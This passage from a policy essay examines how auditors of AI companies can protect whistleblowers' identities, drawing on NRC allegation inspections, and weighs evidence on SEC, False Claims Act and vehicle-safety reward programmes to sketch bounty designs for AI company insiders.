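The guarantee covers only the choice of audit target. Richter and Kusner warn that it gives no protection if the auditor's scope is too narrow, if access logs leak or if the company has other clues. For example, an auditor who visits the biology team on a random date but immediately asks for the first run of one particular test reveals that someone probably reported that test.

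Suppose a company has 200 test runs on file and the auditor normally checks 20 of them at random. If the auditor also includes every run an employee has reported, a reported run is certain to be in the sample, while any other run has about a 10 percent chance. If the company thought there was a 20 percent chance that someone had reported a particular run, seeing that run in the sample would raise its estimate to about 71 percent. If the auditor asks for all 200 runs every time, the company learns nothing from the request.

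The auditor must then read the important run without drawing attention to it. The company may refuse to let sensitive data leave the building, and it can record which files a visitor opens on its systems. One solution is to have an AI agent read all 200 runs, so that the log looks the same for each. The agent may judge the runs less well than a human researcher would, as METR's team found at OpenAI. But an auditor who knows from a report what to look for can give the agent precise instructions that apply to every run.

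Inspectors at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) follow similar principles without the mathematics. The NRC's *Inspections to Review Allegations* (2002) tells them to conduct an inspection prompted by an allegation like any routine one. They should start close to the subject of the report, but not so close that they appear to be looking for a specific problem. If the plant operator asks whether there was an allegation, the inspectors should reply that they cannot discuss it. This reply conceals an allegation only if inspectors also give it when there was none.

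The inspectors interview as many people connected with the subject as they can, one at a time if possible. They may interview the reporter only if a routine inspection would have included her. In the biology case, an auditor would ask all five people who saw the test the same questions. Leaving the engineer out could expose her as much as asking her different questions. The written inspection report never mentions that an allegation prompted the visit.

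If inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) need to speak to a whistleblower privately and cannot do so safely during the inspection, they meet her away from the site, where nobody is likely to recognise them, and travel in a private or rented car. An AI evaluator who shares an office with the staff may find it easier to follow up discreetly, because someone who asks dozens of engineers about their work every week can add a question prompted by a report without anybody noticing. An evaluator who visits for only six days has no such routine, so the same question would be more noticeable.

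### Receiving and sorting reports

An employee who reports anonymously can still be a useful source if the auditor can write back. The auditor might need to ask which version of the model the employee tested, or whether an ordinary document request would turn up the test result. A website for anonymous messages, like those behind some company hotlines, allows this exchange and lets the auditor confirm that several messages came from the same person.

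A reporter may not need to send any documents. If she describes the relevant test run well enough, the auditor can officially request it along with other runs, and the company will find no unusual download in her name.

The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Allegation Program* says that the regulator accepts anonymous concerns but prefers a name and telephone number, so that staff can ask for more detail and tell the person what they found. It also warns that many of its telephones display the caller's number, which staff may record. A person can therefore lose her anonymity by calling from her own phone.

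A lawyer can act as a go-between, confirming that her client works at the company, removing identifying details, and relaying the auditor's questions. But a lawyer costs money and cannot freely pass trade secrets from her client to a private auditor. Beri and Baker recommend that a future AI whistleblower office accept anonymous tips through either a lawyer or an online platform, and that it protect its own systems against intruders. Of the four whistleblowers in their sample who sought anonymity, two later lost it.

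Anonymity also makes retaliation harder to prove. An employee who sues has to connect her punishment to her report, and an employer who never learned her name can more plausibly deny the connection. If she complains of retaliation and the NRC or the Labor Department investigates, her employer will learn who she is. She could keep dated copies of her messages with her lawyer to prove later that she reported before the company acted against her.

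Someone has to decide which reports to investigate and who should investigate them. At the NRC, a review board decides whether to send inspectors specifically for the report, wait for a routine inspection or refer the matter to the plant operator. When the NRC refers a technical concern to the operator, it leaves out names and other identifying details, and it tries to tell the employee beforehand so that she can object. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a US watchdog group, argued that the NRC could largely avoid exposing people by investigating most allegations itself. This objection to referrals is strong in the biology case, because a description of the test would narrow the possible reporters to five people even with every name removed.

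An AI auditor's review board would need somebody who understands model testing and somebody who knows employment law. It should judge reports by their evidence and not only by their number, since one person with a grudge can send reports from 30 anonymous mailboxes. Reviewing reports also takes staff, and Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sort tens of thousands of tips a year. An auditor at a single AI company would get far fewer tips, but each could take a specialist days to check.

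### Dangers that cannot wait

Random schedules and broad questions take time, which the auditor may not have if the company plans to release a dangerous model tomorrow. The NRC says that if an inspector learns of a serious hazard only through an allegation and has no time to consult managers, he should alert the plant operator and ask it to stop the activity, without revealing who reported the hazard.

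Less serious reports don't need an immediate investigation. For example, the NRC (1999) said that a concern about whether a technician had used the correct lubricant might wait until the next scheduled inspection if the component posed little risk. If an issue could endanger people at a reactor, the NRC would normally refer it to the operator within 24 hours. It aimed to resolve technical issues in 180 days on average. An AI auditor could publish similar categories, with examples, so that employees know before they write whether their report is likely to bring an immediate response. In borderline cases, the auditor can ask the reporter whether she would accept a greater risk of exposure in exchange for a faster investigation.

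In the biology case, the auditor may be able to act quickly without mentioning the hidden test. Once the engineer has explained that persistent questioning raises the success rate from 3% to 12%, the auditor can question the model that way itself. If the auditor already does this with every new model, the company will have little reason to suspect a report. The auditor can then ask for a delay based on its own result.

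## Do existing reward programmes uncover more wrongdoing?

Protecting an employee's identity reduces the risk she takes by reporting, and a reward helps compensate her for the risk that remains. The United States has paid whistleblowers on a large scale since the late 1980s, mostly for exposing fraud. The evidence suggests that these rewards uncover more fraud, but very little of that evidence concerns safety.

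### How the SEC pays for tips

Congress created the best-known programme in 2010 and put the SEC in charge of it. The bill to reward reports of smuggled AI chips copies its design.

Suppose an accountant at a listed company discovers that it has reported $50 million of sales that never took place. She can send the SEC a written tip through its website. To qualify for a reward, she must send it voluntarily, which means before the SEC or certain other authorities ask her about the subject. Her information must also be original, which means that it comes from her own knowledge or analysis and that the SEC does not already have it.

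A whistleblower can stay anonymous if a lawyer submits the tip for her, and the SEC need not learn her name until it is about to pay her. The agency is not allowed to disclose anything that could reasonably identify her. It therefore usually blacks out the case name and the percentage awarded when it publishes an award, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024).

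Lawyers, accountants and market specialists sort the tips, and investigators follow up the promising ones. If the accountant's tip leads to a case with sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice and she has 90 days to claim an award. She would receive between 10 and 30 percent of what the SEC collects. If a court orders the company to pay $20 million but the SEC collects only $12 million, her award would be between $1.2 million and $3.6 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who qualified for an award after saving investigators a lot of time, but received nothing because the agency had not yet collected any money.

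The percentage depends mainly on how significant the information was and how much the whistleblower helped. The SEC can reduce it if she took part in the fraud or waited too long to report. Where even the maximum award would be $5 million or less, the SEC starts from the full 30 percent, and it applied that presumption about 90 percent of the time in fiscal 2024. (The US government's fiscal year ends on 30 September.)

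Auditors and compliance staff can rarely claim rewards, because finding wrongdoing is already their job and a reward might tempt them to take a discovery to the government instead of raising it with the company. Compliance officers and internal auditors generally qualify only if a report is needed to prevent serious financial harm, if the company is obstructing an investigation, or if 120 days have passed since they raised the matter internally. Outside accountants normally cannot claim a reward for reporting what they learn during a legally required audit of a company's accounts.

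### Tips and awards since 2023

| Fiscal year | Tips | Tips without the two most frequent senders | People paid | Total awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | About 11,400 | 68 | About $600 million |
| 2024 | About 24,980 | Under 11,000 | 47 | $255 million |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 15,000 | 48 | $60 million |
| 2026 | About 26,000 | Unknown | 65 | $158 million |

The number of tips the SEC receives is a poor measure of how well its programme works, because two people send so many of them. They sent more than 14,000 in fiscal 2024, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024). The SEC announced a record total that year, up 36 percent, but tips from everyone else fell slightly. The following year, tips from everyone else rose from under 11,000 to about 15,000.

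Dividing the number of people paid by the number of tips received doesn't give a success rate, because awards usually go to people who reported years earlier. The details of the awards are more informative. In fiscal 2024, 27 of the 47 people paid had caused the SEC to open an investigation or examination, and the other 20 had contributed significantly to one already under way. About 62 percent of those paid were insiders. The rest were outsiders, who can include investors and competitors.

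Awards fell sharply in fiscal 2025. The SEC denied all 24 claims in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) describes an administration that has played down awards and reduced enforcement generally, while Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026) emphasises that it has kept the programmes in use. Annual totals also vary widely because of a few large cases. Two people shared about $98 million in fiscal 2024, and without that money the year's total would have been $157 million, almost the same as the 2026 figure.

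The decline in enforcement is a better reason for concern, because the SEC pays awards out of penalties. It brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, down from 784 three years earlier. National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* puts the money it ordered wrongdoers to pay at about $860 million, excluding sums already covered by other cases. Even if tips had led to all of those cases and every whistleblower got 30 percent, awards would total at most $258 million. An employee deciding whether to report must now guess how willing the SEC will be to seek penalties when her case ends.

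### Suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act, which dates from the American Civil War, lets private people bring qui tam suits against companies that have defrauded the federal government. Judge Don Willett sets out the procedure in an appeal ruling, *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (2026).

Suppose a nurse knows that her hospital bills Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, for operations that nobody performed. She files a suit that stays secret for at least 60 days, and only the government receives a copy, so it can investigate without alerting the hospital. If the government joins the suit, its lawyers take over. Otherwise she may continue alone. A losing defendant owes three times the government's loss plus penalties, and the whistleblower typically receives 15 to 30 percent of that. On $10 million of false bills, the hospital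 would owe at least $30 million and the nurse could get $4.5 million to $9 million.

A whistleblower's prospects depend heavily on whether the government joins her suit. Mondaq's *Qui Tam Lawsuits Introduce Uncertainty Over Public Authority* reports that the government joined about a quarter of suits between 2009 and mid-2020. Roughly 90 percent of those ended in a settlement, compared with 10 percent of the others. The overall settlement rate was about 30 percent. The government presumably picks the strongest suits, so the gap doesn't show how much its lawyers add.

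Fiscal 2025 was a record year for the False Claims Act. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports that more than $5.3 billion of that total came from qui tam suits, and that whistleblowers filed 1,297 new ones. But The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the total includes a $1.6 billion verdict against a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, which has appealed and so far paid nothing. About 84 percent of the total came from health care, where the government pays the bills and every false claim leaves a record.

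The act's future is not entirely secure. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that qui tam suits violate the Constitution because they give private people powers that belong to properly appointed officers. An appeal court rejected that reasoning on 1 September 2026 but sent the case back to the lower court to decide other constitutional arguments, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions on FCA* (2026). Similar challenges are pending in two more appeal courts, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*.

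The government can also end a suit against the whistleblower's wishes. Brook Jackson worked for Ventavia, a company that ran test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, and she sued over the scientific integrity of the trials. The government at first declined to join the case, then asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would be very burdensome to litigate. In the ruling of 13 November, Willett and his colleagues upheld that dismissal and the dismissal of her separate retaliation claim. A dispute over whether a company tested its product properly is much closer to AI safety than a dispute over a false hospital bill. Jackson's case shows that a government with its own stake in a product can stop a private suit about how the maker tested it.

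### Rewards for reporting unsafe cars

Car safety is a more direct precedent. The Motor Vehicle Safety Whistleblower Act of 2015 allows the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, to pay employees and contractors of car makers, parts suppliers and dealers for information about dangerous defects or failures to report them. The terms resemble the SEC's. Whistleblowers can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected if sanctions exceed $1 million.

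The regulator made its first award in November 2021, to Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai engineer who had told it in 2016 that the company was mishandling faults in its engines. Hyundai dismissed him that year and accused him of leaking trade secrets. In 2020 Hyundai and its affiliate Kia settled allegations that they had recalled 1.6 million vehicles too late and given the regulator inaccurate information. They agreed to penalties of $210 million, of which only $81 million was cash. Kim received more than $24 million, about 30 percent of the cash.

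Kim waited five years for the money. The regulator did not issue final rules for the programme until December 2024, nine years after Congress created it, so an engineer who read the act in 2016 could not have known how it would work in practice. The award also depended on earlier safety law, which requires car makers to tell the regulator about safety defects within days and then recall the vehicles. Hyundai's delay was an offence that carried a fine only because of that duty, and without it Kim could have described the same faults and received nothing.

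### Who exposes corporate fraud

Totals from these programmes can't show how many people would have reported without a reward. The most influential attempt to find out is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009). They examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, starting from shareholder lawsuits and removing those that courts had dismissed or that had settled for small sums. For each case, they searched about 800 news articles to find who first set the exposure in motion. In the Enron case, they credit the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the employee widely known as the Enron whistleblower.

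Employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. To see whether money mattered, Dyck and his co-authors compared industries. Health care companies get much of their revenue from the government, so their employees have a better chance of bringing a qui tam suit. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent in all other industries. The difference remained after the economists controlled for other industry characteristics.

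This is good evidence that rewards work, but it has two weaknesses. One is that it includes few health care cases. Since the overall figure is 17 percent, health care can have made up only about a ninth of the sample, or at most 24 frauds, and employees exposed about ten of those.

The percentages are also shares of the frauds somebody exposed, not of all frauds. Suppose employees in an ordinary industry expose 14 frauds while journalists, regulators and others expose 86. If employees in health care also expose 14 but everyone else exposes only 20, the employees' share is 41 percent (14 out of 34), although they exposed no more frauds than employees in the ordinary industry. Medical billing is hard for outsiders to understand, so this could explain some of the difference.

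Whistleblowers in the sample who won qui tam cases received $46.7 million on average, which reflects the size of the companies. But 82 percent of the employees who gave their names said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. In 45 percent of the cases, the employee stayed unnamed.

Dyck and colleagues also tested whether the employee protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had an effect, and found none. Their data cover only about two years under the act, and the Labor Department dismissed most of the early complaints. The result shows only that protection did little to bring out fraud when employees could seldom enforce it, not that protection is useless.

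### Whether rewards deter fraud

A reward programme that exposes few cases can still be worthwhile if the risk of being reported makes companies behave better. The economist Jetson Leder-Luis tested this for Medicare, using payment records from 1999 to 2016 and data on whistleblower suits from 1987 to 2018. He studied four groups of suits, each about similar frauds, which settled for about $1.9 billion in total. By comparing spending on the disputed treatments with spending on similar ones, he estimated that Medicare saved nearly $19 billion in the following years. Whistleblower.law's *New Economic Study*, a law firm's summary of the research, describes the savings as ten times the settlements.

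The high ratio comes from four frauds large enough to study, and it may be lower for ordinary ones. The savings may also include legitimate treatment that some doctors stopped giving because they feared a lawsuit. The study measures what happens after successful suits, so crediting the whole $19 billion to rewards means assuming that, without them, nobody would have exposed these frauds.

Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) studied the SEC programme. Some companies were already exposed to state laws that reward whistleblowers because state pension funds owned their shares. The new federal rewards therefore changed less for them. After the programme began, the likelihood of accounting fraud at the other companies fell by roughly 12 to 22 percent relative to this group. The comparison is useful because both groups faced the same recession and new financial regulations. Still, researchers can't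 observe undetected fraud, so they rely on indirect signs of it.

### False reports and the cost of sorting them

Bigus and Momsen (2023) conclude in *Whistleblowing*, a review of the law and research, that economic theory predicts rewards will strengthen the incentive to expose misconduct but may also have unwanted side effects. The most obvious side effect is a large number of bad reports.

Deliberate lies are probably the smaller part of this problem. A false accusation earns nothing unless the authorities establish a violation, and lying to the SEC is a crime. Speculation is more tempting. If an employee thinks her vague suspicion has a 1 percent chance of leading to a $2 million award, reporting it is worth $20,000 to her on average, while investigators do most of the work of checking it.

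Dyck, Morse and Zingales found in an earlier version of their paper (2007) that rewards improved detection without increasing frivolous suits. This may not hold for tips, since a tip takes an hour and a lawsuit takes a lawyer and years of work. The SEC's two most frequent senders averaged about 16 tips each per day in fiscal 2025. The agency can bar people who file three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five that year, but this doesn't stop anyone from sending worthless tips.

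Bad reports also harm honest whistleblowers. In laboratory games about fraud, bad reports made the players acting as prosecutors less inclined to investigate, so true reports were less likely to have any effect.

A reward programme also needs staff to decide who gets paid. The SEC's Office of the Whistleblower has 18 attorneys besides its managers and spends much of its time on award claims. Several other groups of lawyers review most of its recommendations, and a separate office sorts the tips. In fiscal 2024, the Office of the Whistleblower received 396 award applications, and the SEC issued 163 final decisions. The awards themselves come from a fund financed by wrongdoers' penalties, so they cost taxpayers nothing.

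*SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that whistleblowers' lawyers say AI is causing a surge of tips, though they expect some of these to produce strong cases eventually. AI can make a weak suspicion read like a professional complaint, so investigators can no longer treat careful writing as a sign that the sender is well informed.

### Money and conscience

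Paying people to do what they consider right may make them less willing to do it. The economist Stefano Fiorin tested this by asking employees of Afghanistan's education ministry to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance. He randomly varied whether they received money for reporting an absence and whether they believed the report could get the colleague punished.

| What employees believed about their reports | Reported an absence without a reward | Reported an absence with a reward |
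|---|---|---|
| The colleague might be punished | 15% | 10% |
| The report would not reach the government | 6% | 12% |

In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin found that paying people to report doubled reporting when a report could not hurt anyone, but reduced it by a third when it could. Fiorin interprets this as an aversion to being paid for harming others. The payments were small and many people would forgive the offence, so the result may not apply to a multimillion-dollar award for exposing a serious danger. But it suggests that small bounties could discourage reporting, especially when a report would get a junior colleague into trouble.

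Other experiments are more favourable to rewards. Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo (2020) had participants play employees who could report a manager for making money at the public's expense. Rewards made them considerably more likely to report and did not noticeably weaken the effect of other people's approval or disapproval. Because participants were reporting a boss who harmed the public, this experiment resembles corporate misconduct more closely than the one on teachers' attendance does.

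Real whistleblowers tend to deny that money motivated them. Aaron Kesselheim, David Studdert and Michelle Mello interviewed the 26 whistleblowers mentioned earlier for *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (2010). All 26 said that they had not sued for the reward. They received between $100,000 and $42 million, with a median of about $3 million, and most thought their reward was small compared with the time they had spent and the damage to their careers.

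The interviews covered only cases that the Justice Department had joined and that had recovered money. As Bankhead (2010) reports, the researchers warned that unsuccessful whistleblowers may have had worse experiences and that some interviewees may have chosen answers to make a good impression. Interviewees who were motivated by a large reward would be unlikely to say so.

Even sincere answers would not show that the reward was unnecessary, because a person with no interest in getting rich may still need it to afford a lawyer. Lawyers in qui tam cases commonly work for a share of the award. Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a percentage of the penalty.

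### Waiting for the penalty to grow

An employee who will receive a share of the penalty might let a fraud continue so that the penalty grows. Suppose a company would pay $20 million if she reported today and $30 million if she reported in a year. With a 20 percent share, waiting would raise her award from $4 million to $6 million.

But a colleague may report first. If there is a 30 percent chance of that during the year, and she would then get nothing, waiting is worth $4.2 million on average, barely more than reporting now. If the SEC also cut her share to 15 percent for the delay, waiting would be worth only $3.15 million. The SEC reduced three awards for unreasonable delay in fiscal 2024 and eight in fiscal 2025. Under the False Claims Act, normally only the first person to sue over a particular fraud can pursue the case, which gives colleagues a strong reason to hurry.

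These safeguards against delay are weakest when only one person knows about the wrongdoing. She doesn't have to worry that someone else will report it first, and she can claim that she needed the time to collect evidence. Waiting is also more harmful when the danger is physical, because a court can't undo an injury the way it can order a company to repay another year of stolen money.

### Going around the company

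Business groups complain that rewards encourage employees to ignore internal channels. *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020), from the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, would limit whistleblowers who sue without first reporting internally to 10 percent of the recovery, and cap every award at $15 million. The law firm Debevoise sees a similar problem in a reward programme that the Justice Department began in 2024. The department pays only for misconduct it doesn't already know about, so an employee who tells her company first risks losing the award if the company reports itself.

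Most whistleblowers first try to get the problem fixed within their company, even where rewards are available. This was true of most SEC award winners and of 18 of the 22 insiders whom Kesselheim and his co-authors interviewed.

The SEC also encourages internal reporting. Using an internal channel can raise an award, and if an employee goes to the SEC within 120 days of reporting internally, the SEC treats her report as if it had arrived on the day she reported internally, so she keeps her place ahead of anyone who reports in between. One whistleblower received more than $37 million in fiscal 2024 after persistent internal complaints led the employer to investigate and report itself. The National Whistleblower Center (2019) argues that the False Claims Act gives companies a reason to run effective compliance programmes.

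The Institute for Legal Reform's limit of 10 percent would most hurt employees whose managers ordered the fraud, since those employees have the best reasons not to report internally. The car safety act handles this better. It generally denies awards to people who skipped a protected internal channel, but it makes exceptions for those who reasonably expected retaliation or thought the company already knew.

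### Britain's change of course

British officials used to reject rewards. In July 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England's regulatory arm advised a parliamentary committee against paying whistleblowers in finance. They saw no evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports to regulators. They also expected a scheme to benefit only a few people, cost a lot to run and undermine companies' own reporting channels.

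Dyck and his co-authors had already published their health care comparison by then, but it concerned lawsuits, and the SEC's programme was only three years old. The officials had better grounds for saying that there was little evidence on tips to regulators than for recommending against a trial that could have produced some.

Britain has since moved towards rewards, one agency at a time. In 2023 the competition regulator raised its maximum payment for information about cartels from £100,000 to £250,000. In November 2025 the tax authority introduced an American-style scheme that pays 15 to 30 percent of the tax recovered when a tip brings in at least £1.5 million. *The Inside Track* (Lockhart, 2024), written for the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, examined rewards for exposing economic crime and drew on interviews with officials, lawyers and academics in Britain, the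 US, Canada and Australia. According to *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* (Sadoudi, 2026), the institute found that awards increase reporting.

Like fraud, cartels and tax evasion are illegal, leave financial records, and produce a sum of money from which the state can pay the whistleblower.

### From fraud to safety

Some fraud cases do involve physical danger. A hospital that performs unnecessary operations cheats Medicare and harms its patients, and a qui tam suit can stop both. But the whistleblower is paid because the bill was false, so she would have no claim under the act if the hospital had described a dangerous operation honestly.

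Successful safety reports are also harder to count. An exposed fraud leads to a settlement, and Leder-Luis could measure deterrence because Medicare records what it pays. A warning that leads a company to fix a product before anyone gets hurt may leave no penalty or accident to count. Researchers who counted only fines would miss the most valuable reports. Kim's report would appear in such a count only because the recall came after engines had failed.

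Car recalls could still provide better evidence. Carmakers have to tell the regulator when they learned of a defect, so researchers could check whether carmakers have reacted faster since Congress introduced rewards in 2015. Makers of household appliances would be a reasonable comparison, since they must also report dangerous defects but US law offers their employees no similar reward.

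## What would a bounty for AI company insiders have to look like?

Most reward programmes pay whistleblowers a share of a penalty, but many of the dangers that worry AI company staff come from legal conduct. For example, an engineer might report that her company published only the gentler of two biology tests. If that was legal, there would be no penalty to share. If it violated California's SB 53, the penalty would be at most $1 million, and she would have no right to a share under that law. A useful bounty would therefore need larger penalties or another source of money.

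### What could earn an award today

The engineer has the best chance of an award if her company also misled investors, for example by telling them that its model gives almost no help with biological weapons. If the SEC won the case, she could claim the usual whistleblower's share of the sanctions. Debevoise reports that the SEC created a unit in February 2025 to pursue fraud involving new technologies, including AI. But by March 2026, the agency had charged only one AI-related fraud case under its current leadership. The time limit for bringing fraud cases extends beyond this administration, so a tip that doesn't lead to a case now might still lead to an award later.

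An employee might also bring a qui tam suit if her company sold a model to a federal agency and falsely certified that it had run the safety tests required by the contract. Since July 2025 the Justice Department has also paid for tips about price fixing, bid rigging and similar crimes. Mondaq's *DOJ's Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program Pays Early Dividends* (2026) describes the first payment, $1 million for exposing bid rigging at a company that auctions used vehicles.

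| What the company did | Possible award today | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Misled investors about safety tests or audits | 10–30% of what the SEC collects | Sanctions above $1 million |
| Falsely certified safety tests to a federal customer | Typically 15–30% of the recovery | A false claim for government money |
| Fixed prices or rigged bids with competitors | 15–30% of the criminal fine | A fine of at least $1 million and some link to the US Postal Service, which funds the awards |
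| Misled only the public about a catastrophic risk | None | |
| Released a dangerous model without breaking any law | None | |

### What economic theory says about the size of rewards

*A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2016) models how much a government should pay whistleblowers when they suffer for reporting and some reports are false. *Of Snitches and Riches* (Givati, 2017), a less technical account, explains that the aim is to deter violations with the smallest possible reward. That reward depends on what the violator gains, what the whistleblower loses and how likely a true report is to succeed.

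If hiding a test result earns a company $10 million and the penalty is $20 million, the company has a financial reason to obey only if it thinks the chance of having to pay is above 50 percent. With a penalty of $12.5 million, that chance would have to be above 80 percent. A smaller penalty therefore requires a larger reward, because more witnesses have to come forward. Givati points out that minor violations may thus need higher rewards than serious ones. But if the penalty is only $1 million, no reward can make it large enough to deter the company, because even certain exposure would cost the company less than it gained. Bad publicity might still deter it. Beri and Baker recommend penalties large enough to outweigh the expected gain from breaking the law.

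Givati would pay more to young employees of a start-up than to car workers close to retirement, because the start-up employees have more of their careers to lose. AI researchers are an extreme case. Beri and Baker cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. But Givati also found, in the same 2016 paper, that the best reward does not always rise with how much the whistleblower stands to lose. A plausible reason is that hiring investigators, an alternative also covered in the paper, eventually becomes cheaper. For AI companies, that would be an argument for giving auditors deeper access instead of offering larger bounties.

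False reports weaken deterrence because they can lead to penalties for innocent companies too. Suppose investigators penalise half of all guilty companies and 20 percent of innocent ones, and the penalty is $20 million. A company's expected penalty is then $10 million if it breaks the law and $4 million if it doesn't, so breaking the law adds only $6 million. Givati concludes that the reward should be higher when false reports are more likely to succeed, because a higher reward brings out disproportionately more true reports. Beri and Baker prefer to give the office that receives tips enough staff to reject the false ones.

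They also argue that a reward must be smaller than the penalty. If a company had to pay $10 million and the whistleblower received $12 million, the two could arrange a violation and split the extra $2 million.

Employees' motives also complicate the design of a bounty. In *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, Heyes and Kapur (2009) compared several psychological theories of why employees report. They studied how severe penalties should be and how often regulators should follow up tips, not how much to pay whistleblowers. They found that the best policy depends on which theory is right. Imposing the largest possible penalty is not generally best, and neither is pursuing every complaint, even if doing so costs nothing. For example, an employee with a grudge may welcome a fine that could ruin the company, while one who only wants a dangerous model fixed may keep quiet to protect her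 colleagues' jobs. Raising fines to fund bounties could therefore silence some people who would have reported without being paid.

Large rewards may also discourage employees from trying to prevent a violation. In a model by Iwasaki (2025), internal reporting becomes more common as outside rewards grow, then declines and finally stops. According to Iwasaki's summary, *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting*, the decline occurs because an employee who persuades her company not to commit a crime avoids the distress that would have followed but gives up the chance of a reward. Many people would give up an expected $30,000 to avoid that distress, but fewer would give up $3 million. This is a serious objection to very large awards for reporting AI dangers, where stopping a release matters more than punishing it afterwards. A programme could reduce the problem by also paying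 employees whose internal warnings demonstrably stopped a violation.

### One engineer's calculation

An employee's expected financial gain from reporting is roughly

q·s·F − r·L,

where q is the chance that her report leads to a penalty, s is her share, F is the penalty, r is the chance of retaliation and L is what retaliation would cost her.

Assume F is $1 million, s is 30 percent, q is 10 percent, r is 60 percent and L is $2 million. The penalty F is the most that SB 53 allows for one violation, and the loss L is close to the equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI. The value of r comes from a sample of famous whistleblowers and is probably too high for ordinary ones. The value of q is a guess.

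With these numbers, the reward is worth $30,000 on average and retaliation costs $1.2 million, so reporting leaves her $1.17 million worse off. The penalty would have to be $40 million for her to break even.

| Change to the example | Penalty at which she breaks even |
|---|---|
| None | $40 million |
| Better protection halves the chance of retaliation | $20 million |
| Better investigators double the chance of a penalty | $20 million |
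| She receives the whole penalty | $12 million |
| Somebody replaces 80% of what she loses | $8 million |
| She is a contractor with only $200,000 to lose | $4 million |

A percentage reward appeals most to people with little equity. That appeal may be useful, since contractors do much of the testing, but the reward is less likely to persuade a senior researcher who was in the meeting where managers decided to hide a test result.

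Even a $40 million penalty may not be enough. The engineer would have a 10 percent chance of receiving $12 million and a 60 percent chance of losing $2 million. If the two are independent, she has a 54 percent chance of losing the money and receiving no award, and most people would refuse that gamble. Awards also take years. If she waited five years and discounted the award by 5 percent a year, the penalty would have to be about $51 million to offset the delay.

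Congress has considered penalties on this scale. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft bill from June that would have required the largest developers to undergo outside audits twice a year and fined them up to $1 million a day for noncompliance. Forty days of maximum fines would bring the engineer to her break-even point if the law also gave her 30 percent of the money. The bill's safety provisions later became the FRONTIER Act.

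An employee who reports for moral reasons needs less money. In the original example, she would report if she were willing to give up more than $1.17 million to do what she thinks is right. If better protection halved the risk of retaliation, that threshold would fall to $570,000.

What reporting is worth to her may also depend on whether anybody acts on it. She might, for example, be willing to give up $3 million to be sure of stopping a dangerous release. In that case, a report with a 10 percent chance of stopping it is worth $300,000 to her, far too little to make up for the risk. If an auditor who understands the test and can delay the release raises that chance to 40 percent, reporting is worth $1.2 million to her, and adding even the $30,000 expected reward is then enough to outweigh the risk. A competent recipient could therefore do more than a large bounty to persuade someone like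 her to report.

### Five ways to pay

| Design | Who decides | What she has to show | Who could qualify | Main risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a penalty | A regulator or court | A violation that carries a penalty | Most insiders and some outsiders, but seldom auditors | Waiting for the penalty to grow |
| Fixed sum by severity | A regulator or expert panel | A danger or act of concealment on a published list | Whoever the rules name | Exaggerating the severity |
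| Payment for lost income | A court or independent trustee | A good-faith report and a loss that followed from it | Anyone punished for reporting, including safety staff | Reporting just before an expected dismissal |
| Independent fund | The fund's board | Whatever its rules require, perhaps only good faith | Insiders and sometimes their supporters | Funders favouring reports that suit them |
| Bounty in an audit contract | A neutral arbitrator | A material gap between what the company declared and the truth | The company's staff, but not the audit team | Staff creating errors, or the company writing narrow terms |

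#### A share of the penalty

Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers a larger share of penalties than the SEC's 10 to 30 percent, unless the penalties are very large. Julie Menin's bill in New York City would also pay whistleblowers a share of the fines.

Some proposals would give the entire fine to whoever exposes a violation. One is the economist Robin Hanson's system of "fine-insured bounties", in which people also carry insurance against fines. *Fine insured bounties as AI deterrent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes using this system to stop AI development itself. The post acknowledges that developers who turned themselves in would be paying the fine to themselves. Beri and Baker's rule that the reward must be smaller than the penalty would solve this problem.

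The website Extinction Bounties promotes a similar scheme and presents the suspicion it would create as a benefit, since any colleague, intern or boss might be collecting evidence. Such suspicion would probably deter some violations, but managers would tell fewer people about awkward results, and researchers might stop asking one another whether a result looks dangerous. Auditors would then have fewer witnesses and worse records. The site discusses collusion, false tips and chilling effects on a separate page, *The Catches*.

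#### Fixed sums

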